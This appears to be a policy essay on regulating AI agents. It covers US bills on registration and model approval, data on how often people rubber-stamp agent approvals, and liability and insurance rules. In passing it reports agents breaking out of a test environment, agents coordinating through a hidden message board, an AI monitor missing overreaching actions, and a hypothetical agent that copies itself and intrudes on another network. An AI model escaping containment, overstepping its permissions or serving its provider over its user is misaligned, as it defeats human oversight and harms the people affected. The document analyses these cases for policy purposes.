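Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would reward agent companies for registering by giving their agents access to large platforms. Users would have the right to delegate their access to an agent, and the platforms would have to provide an interface through which registered agents could do what the user can. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) gives the threshold for a large platform as 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent company would have to register with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, before its agent could use the interface, and the FTC could remove the company from the register for violations. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that civil penalties could apply for each affected user.

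In return, the agent would owe its user duties of loyalty similar to those a lawyer owes a client. It would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, keep a real-time record of its actions and protect the user's data. Its provider could not use that data for advertising or let the agent make the provider money at the user's expense. The user could not waive these duties.

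A company registers voluntarily if doing so is more profitable than staying out. Let R be its yearly earnings through the official interface, K the cost of the duties, and U what it would earn by logging in with customers' passwords instead. If p is the chance of being caught unregistered and F the penalty, the company registers when

R − K > U − pF.

Suppose a company would earn $5 million with a registered agent (R) and $3 million with an unregistered one (U), and registration costs $1 million (K). The company registers even if nobody punishes unregistered agents. But if the platforms make the interface slow or limited enough to cut R to $3.5 million, the company makes $500,000 less by registering than by staying out. With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would then have to exceed $5 million to make registering worthwhile. The register therefore depends on the FTC policing Amazon's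 interface as well as the agents that use it.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and in August an appeals court accepted that the customer is the one accessing Amazon's site. As long as that reasoning stands, providers of such agents have less need to register.

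An agent's loyalty to its user is harder to check than its registration. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes that reliable records of why an agent acted don't yet exist, and that when several agents interact, nobody may be able to trace a bad result to one of them. If an agent books a $400 hotel, the log may show which hotels it considered but not whether a commission influenced the choice. An auditor could test this by giving the agent hundreds of identical requests and changing only which hotel pays its provider. The test would take time, and the auditor would have to repeat it whenever the provider updated the agent.

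The bill would let independent bodies certify agents, and a court would presume that a certified provider complied unless someone proved otherwise. If certifiers can't measure loyalty, that presumption would protect disloyal agents too. Goodman also worries that an administration could use a register to shut a company it disliked out of every large platform. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire the commissioners of independent agencies, which makes the FTC less independent. Warner's bill is still in committee, and it doesn't settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

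### Approval before release

Three proposals in Congress would regulate AI models instead of agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

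The three bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems long before release, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

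Suppose the new regulator has enough staff to evaluate 20 models a year and companies finish 30. The other ten must wait if release requires approval, but go on sale unexamined if the government has only a power to block. A staff shortage therefore harms companies under a licence and the public under a power to block. Companies that are waiting also have a reason to want a better-funded regulator. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to speed up the review of their medicines, and approvals became much faster. But a regulator that depends on fees and is under pressure from impatient applicants may become too willing to approve.

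A licence tied to release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July intrusion. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators might have noticed the agents' message board in May, when an OpenAI team first saw one. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and agents can improve a great deal in that time. The secret federal framework for early access to models already works somewhat like a licence, but it has no basis in statute.

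#### Voluntary standards

On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The news site Common Dreams reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy agents.

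Singapore's media and technology regulator issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, name people who are accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. In *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's data office contrasts this bottom-up approach with China's top-down one.

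Careful companies can adopt voluntary standards straight away, and customers can write them into contracts. Courts may later treat the standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. But companies that cut corners to save money, the ones regulators most need to reach, have no reason to adopt them.

### How often people approve without checking

Many of these rules rely on a person to approve or supervise what the agent does, so their effect depends heavily on how people respond when an agent asks for permission. The best data come from coding agents, which ask often. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its requests.

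That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who reads every request should approve 93% of them if 93% are harmless. A better measure of attention would be how many of the harmful requests people approved, but Anthropic doesn't give that number. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more direct evidence. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening. Nobody has shown which approach is safer, but only approving each step complies with a rule that requires a decision before each action.

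Programmers can usually undo an agent's change, so they lose little by approving it unread. Doctors behave similarly, even though they have more at stake. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about drug safety. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors had good reason to override them and came to expect that the next one would be irrelevant too.

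A warning's design makes a large difference to whether people heed it. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, so design can't explain the whole gap. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing, so people clearly don't dismiss every warning.

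An agent that asks for approval less often may therefore get more careful answers. A user who spends ten seconds on each of 40 requests spends almost seven minutes in total and studies none of them closely. If the agent asks only before the two steps she can't undo, she can spend two minutes on each and still save time. Singapore's framework recommends this approach, with approval at important checkpoints and regular checks that the human oversight works. But steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to harm, as Mitchell and colleagues warned, and the agent wouldn't ask the user about them.

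Someone also has to decide which steps need human approval. The model may misjudge a step or lose the instruction to ask, so it is safer to enforce the rule in the software that controls the agent's permissions, as with a bank's limit on what an agent may pay. Inspectors can test that software without having to judge whether the human approvers are paying attention.

Anthropic's remedy was to have a second AI model judge most actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. It may well do better than a tired person, but using it wouldn't satisfy a law that requires human approval.

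### Whether a condition is easier to enforce than a ban

A ban gives the companies that know most about their agents a strong reason to hide them. Some of those companies will disclose their agents if the rules permit them on conditions, but under each rule someone still has little reason to comply.

| Rule | What a company gains by complying | Who may stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing rules | The right to offer its service to the public | People who install a free agent themselves |
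| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Access to the European market | Companies whose general-purpose agents customers put to high-risk uses |
| AI AGENT Act | Access to the largest platforms | Agents that work through the user's own browser |
| MONITOR Act | Permission to release a model | Companies that use a model only internally |
| Singapore's framework | A recognised standard to show customers | Any company that doesn't care to follow it |

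Registration also makes an inspector's first task easier, because she only has to check whether an agent is on the list, not decide whether it is "fully autonomous". If the agent identifies itself with a digital signature, software can do this check in a fraction of a second.

But she then has to check whether the registered agent behaves as its developer promised, which she wouldn't have to do under a ban. Suppose 10,000 agents are registered, one audit takes an expert two weeks, and the regulator has 50 experts who each complete 23 audits a year. They can audit 1,150 agents a year, so the average agent is audited about once every nine years, though its developer may update it every few weeks. Even if audits caught every violation, p would be about 11.5% a year, and the penalty would have to be almost nine times the yearly gain from breaking the rules to deter violations.

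The regulator could improve these odds by auditing agents that move money or handle medical records more often than those that sort newsletters. It could also use software to search providers' logs for approvals made too quickly for a person to have reviewed them. But developers would learn to add a short delay to automatic approvals, and the regulator would then need to plant errors to check whether a person was reviewing the agent's actions.

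## Liability and insurance as a substitute for prohibition

A regulator that can audit each agent only once in nine years will miss most of what goes wrong. Liability law relies less on inspectors, because the people an agent harms have a reason to find out who is responsible and demand compensation. Liability law also doesn't require a definition of autonomy. A company may sell any agent, but if it must pay for the harm the agent causes, it has a financial reason to supervise the agent, and to withdraw it if the harm costs more than the agent earns.

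### What a provider does when it has to pay

Suppose an agent earns its provider $100 per customer and causes other people an average loss of $30. Supervision would cost $20 and cut that loss to $5.

| Situation | Provider keeps without supervision | Provider keeps with supervision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 | $80 | Skips supervision |
| Full liability | $70 | $75 | Supervises |
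| Full liability, but its assets cover only a third of any loss | $90 | About $78 | Skips supervision |

Supervision is worthwhile for society because it costs $20 and prevents $25 of loss. But the provider will choose it only if it expects to pay for more than 80% of the losses it causes. It may pay for less because it lacks the money or because victims never sue. If a third of victims never learn that an agent harmed them, as a rejected job applicant might not, even a rich provider will skip supervision, because it expects to pay for only about two-thirds of the losses.

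If supervision cost $8 instead of $20, the provider that can pay only a third of any loss would supervise too, though it would gain only 33 cents per customer.

### Fault, strict liability and the choice of who pays

The example assumes strict liability, under which the provider pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Supervision counts as reasonable care here because it costs $20 and prevents $25 of loss. A provider that skips it therefore owes the full $30 and keeps $70. If the provider supervises, it owes nothing and keeps $80, and the victims bear the remaining $5 of loss.

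Negligence therefore gives the provider a stronger reason to supervise, as long as a court can tell good supervision from bad, which is hard when the evidence is a log of approval clicks. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge the supervision. Strict liability also removes agents that, even when supervised, cause more harm than they earn after supervision costs. Under negligence, an agent that earned only $22 would still leave the provider $2 after supervision costs, while causing $5 of loss. Under strict liability, the provider would have to cover that loss too, so it would lose $3 and drop the agent.

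The law must also decide who is liable among the developer that trained the model, the deployer that puts the agent to work, and the user who gives it instructions. With the recruiter's email assistant, the employer can review rejections, the assistant's maker can build in a pause that the software enforces, and the developer can make the model less likely to ignore instructions. If only one of them pays for the harm, the others have little reason to take these precautions. Contracts can also shift liability, as banks have done by making customers responsible for their agents' payments. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developers of models that other companies build on.

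Courts have decided few cases on liability for AI systems. The best known concerns a chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a discount that didn't exist. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot only answered questions, so the case offers little guidance on liability for an agent that acts on its own over many steps.

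A case closer to the recruiter's assistant is at an earlier stage. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted on the employers' behalf. The judge didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated, but the ruling shows that a software supplier can't assume that only the employer can be held liable for a rejection.

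### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as Air Canada did, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

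California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule is simple but probably not very powerful. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had attempted this defence, but in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted that it would have worked. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill could amount to strict liability. The committee disagreed, because a plaintiff must still prove whatever the law already required, such as carelessness.

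The final text also leaves defendants a similar argument, because California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can't defend itself by blaming the agent, but it can argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agent did. Legislative staff had expected the bill to bar this foreseeability argument too, and the committee's summary of the bill as amended in April 2025 lists no exception for it.

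### Harms that nobody foresaw

How far that argument succeeds depends on how precisely a court describes the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls a home's appliances, switches on the stove at night and starts a fire. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted that particular chain of events, while the injured resident will say that fire is an obvious risk of putting software in charge of a stove.

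Abungu, affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, shows that US courts consider foreseeability at three stages. First, a judge decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. A jury then decides whether the developer breached that duty, considering how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The exact injury needn't be foreseeable at this stage. Two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Finally, the jury decides whether the injury was close enough to the risk that made the conduct careless.

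Abungu is most concerned about the duty stage, where a judge who looks too closely at the details can end a case before it reaches a jury. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage, but most states haven't. Abungu wants courts in those states to ask only whether an agent could foreseeably cause physical injury by malfunctioning, being misused or pursuing the wrong goal. Juries would still examine the details at later stages, so a developer wouldn't have to pay for every freak accident.

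The argument for this change is that developers choose unpredictability. They adopt models whose workings they can't explain because these models perform better, and they let agents make decisions because customers will pay for that. Abungu says developers could have used more transparent methods, such as decision trees. But a decision tree couldn't run the recruiter's email assistant, so her supplier's choice was whether to sell an opaque agent at all. Since the supplier chose to sell one, it seems fair to make it pay for foreseeable kinds of harm. The fact that every competitor made the same choice doesn't excuse the supplier, because courts have often found practices careless even when a whole industry followed them.

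Each publicised accident also weakens the defence that the harm was unforeseeable. After July 2026, for example, a developer could hardly argue that nobody foresaw agents breaking out of a test environment.

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, though, and office agents mostly cause financial loss. American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm. Someone who loses a job offer because of an email assistant's error would usually need to sue on a basis other than negligence, such as discrimination law.

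US law on defective products wouldn't necessarily be stricter than negligence law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that since 1998, influential guidance for judges has treated design defects much like negligence, by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

### Europe after the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove their cases. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had led to the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement among governments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. One committee of the European Parliament had already called it premature and unnecessary,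 according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

A new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. Covington (2025), a law firm, explains that manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and that products now include software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that claimants gain access to evidence and that courts may presume a defect, or its link to the damage, unless the manufacturer disproves it. The withdrawn proposal contained much the same aids to proof. The directive's rules apply only to products put into circulation after 8 December 2026.

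The directive covers physical and psychological injury, property damage, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If an agent wiped someone's private mailbox, the owner might have a claim, but the rejected job applicant would not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It also exempts free software developed outside any business, which could include agents published by volunteers. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, but they can usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. If a developer doesn't fully understand its agent, that exception could revive the dispute over foreseeability.

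### Finding out which agent did it

All these rules assume that the victim knows whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and every company involved blames someone else's AI.

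Srinivasan (2026) notes that the liability rules legislators are now writing assume a single agent with a single supplier, but one agent can divide work among specialised agents from different companies. In the Hugging Face attack, it hardly mattered for liability which of the roughly 700 agents did what, since all of them were OpenAI's. If they had belonged to ten companies, each company could have blamed the others.

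Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean linking each action to a responsible person, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. Digital signatures and registers would help, but anyone who might be held liable has a reason to avoid them. Arbel and colleagues also want "thick" identification, which would distinguish one agent from another so that the law can punish the agent itself. They argue that people can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by its employees, so the law needs a way to influence the agent directly.

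One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. Every contract or payment would need the A-corp's digital certificate, which would be traceable to its owners. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its agents need, and a court could seize these if the agents caused harm. Agents pursuing a long-term goal would then have a reason to avoid causing harm and to keep badly behaved agents from using the certificate.

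The link to human owners would be useful even if nothing else in the plan worked. Deterring the agents is more speculative, because it requires them to have stable goals and to act on the threat of losing resources. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that recent research has challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences. An owner could also give an A-corp so little money that it couldn't cover the harm it caused, like the provider that can pay a third of its losses. The law could address this by requiring a minimum amount of capital or letting victims sue the owner.

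### Legal duties for an agent

The rules that make employers liable for their employees' wrongs also leave a gap. They apply only when the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one because present law gives it no duties. If a company's employee broke into a neighbour's network, the neighbour could sue the company without showing that its managers were careless, but if an agent did it, the neighbour might have to prove that some person was at fault.

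O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose giving AI agents legal duties but not rights. They would also require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users order them to. They expect that without this requirement, some customers would prefer "AI henchmen", agents that break the law when doing so helps their user and is likely to go unpunished. Models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody would have to translate the law into code.

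Critics object that many laws depend on intent, which a machine may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that intention is largely a disposition to pursue an end, and a court can look for this in behaviour without settling whether the agent has a mind. The law also already places duties on some entities without full legal personality. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to Spanish entities that have no legal personality. In Spain, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax.

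Imposing a legal duty on an agent doesn't give it money to pay damages, so a person or company still has to pay. The law could instead base that party's liability on what a human would have owed for the same conduct. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, for example, would make developers of certain models strictly liable for certain harms to third parties if an adult who did the same thing would have committed a crime or a civil wrong. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise argue that courts should attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without treating the system as a legal person.

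The design requirement is more valuable where suing is hardest. Legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from damages, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring proof that an agent is designed to obey the law before a government can use it in high-stakes work. This is a form of licensing, and someone would have to test whether the agent obeys the law when nobody is checking.

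### Exclusions and new policies

Insurance could solve this problem for a provider that can pay only a third of its losses. Suppose the law requires the provider to insure against the whole loss, and the insurer charges exactly the expected cost, which is $30 without supervision and $5 with it. The provider keeps $75 if it supervises and $70 if it doesn't, so it supervises even if it has no assets. It wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it keeps $90 without insurance or supervision.

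The result also depends on the insurer knowing which providers supervise their agents. If it can't tell and charges everyone the same premium, each provider saves $20 by skipping supervision.

In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion gives a large company a reason to supervise its AI agents or buy separate cover, but when a company has few assets, the main effect is that victims go unpaid.

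Insurers have few past claims on which to base premiums. The law is also unsettled, and the insurance scholar Anat Lior said in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI makes both foreseeability and causation less clear.

Insurers also have to worry about many losses happening at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and rarely more than $130 million. If the companies all use the same model and the accidents come from a faulty update that affects all of them, the insurer may pay nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the hundredth. The average is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer.

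Other companies want to insure the risk. In 2025 Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a plan to combine insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer can act much like a regulator. It can refuse to cover a company until the company limits an agent's permissions, and it can raise the premium after an accident without having to prove a violation in court. Insurers did something similar in computer security after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, when many began to require customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

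An insurer cares about the claims it will have to pay, which may be much smaller than the harm. It has no reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit or losses that victims can't prove. Competing insurers can also win customers by asking applicants fewer questions.

Compulsory insurance would stop companies from going uninsured to avoid insurers' conditions. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left both strict liability and compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous models in the United States.

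Compulsory insurance could turn into a ban that no legislature voted for, because if every insurer excluded autonomous agents, no company could lawfully sell one. A government could avoid this by offering cover itself, but it would then have to set the price and check the agents. Compulsory insurance would also be hard to enforce against people who run free agent software on their own laptops, because police can't spot an uninsured agent the way they can check a passing car.

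### Losses too large to pay

Liability can't deter a company from risking a harm far larger than everything it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth. In the worked example, the provider supervised only if it expected to pay more than 80% of the damage. Raising the award wouldn't deter the developer any further, just as raising the fine wouldn't deter the startup with $2 million in the bank. Insurers can't pay more than they own either. And if the harm were a pandemic or a complete loss of control over AI, there might be no working court to hear the case.

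Weil proposes that when a small accident shows a developer was also risking a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a careless practice leads to a thousand small accidents for every $1 trillion disaster. An extra $1 billion in damages for each small accident would make the developer bear the full expected cost of the disaster. This works only if small accidents come first, and juries would have to guess the odds. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so an accident that did $10 million of damage could hardly support a $1 billion award.

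*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for research into combining several approaches to harm from autonomous AI. Nuclear power is an older example of such a combination. Since 1957, US law has required reactor operators to carry insurance and limited their liability for accidents. Their policies and a shared industry fund now cover about $16 billion, far less than the worst accident could cost. To prevent such an accident, the government licenses every reactor and stations its own inspectors at the plants rather than relying on the fear of lawsuits.
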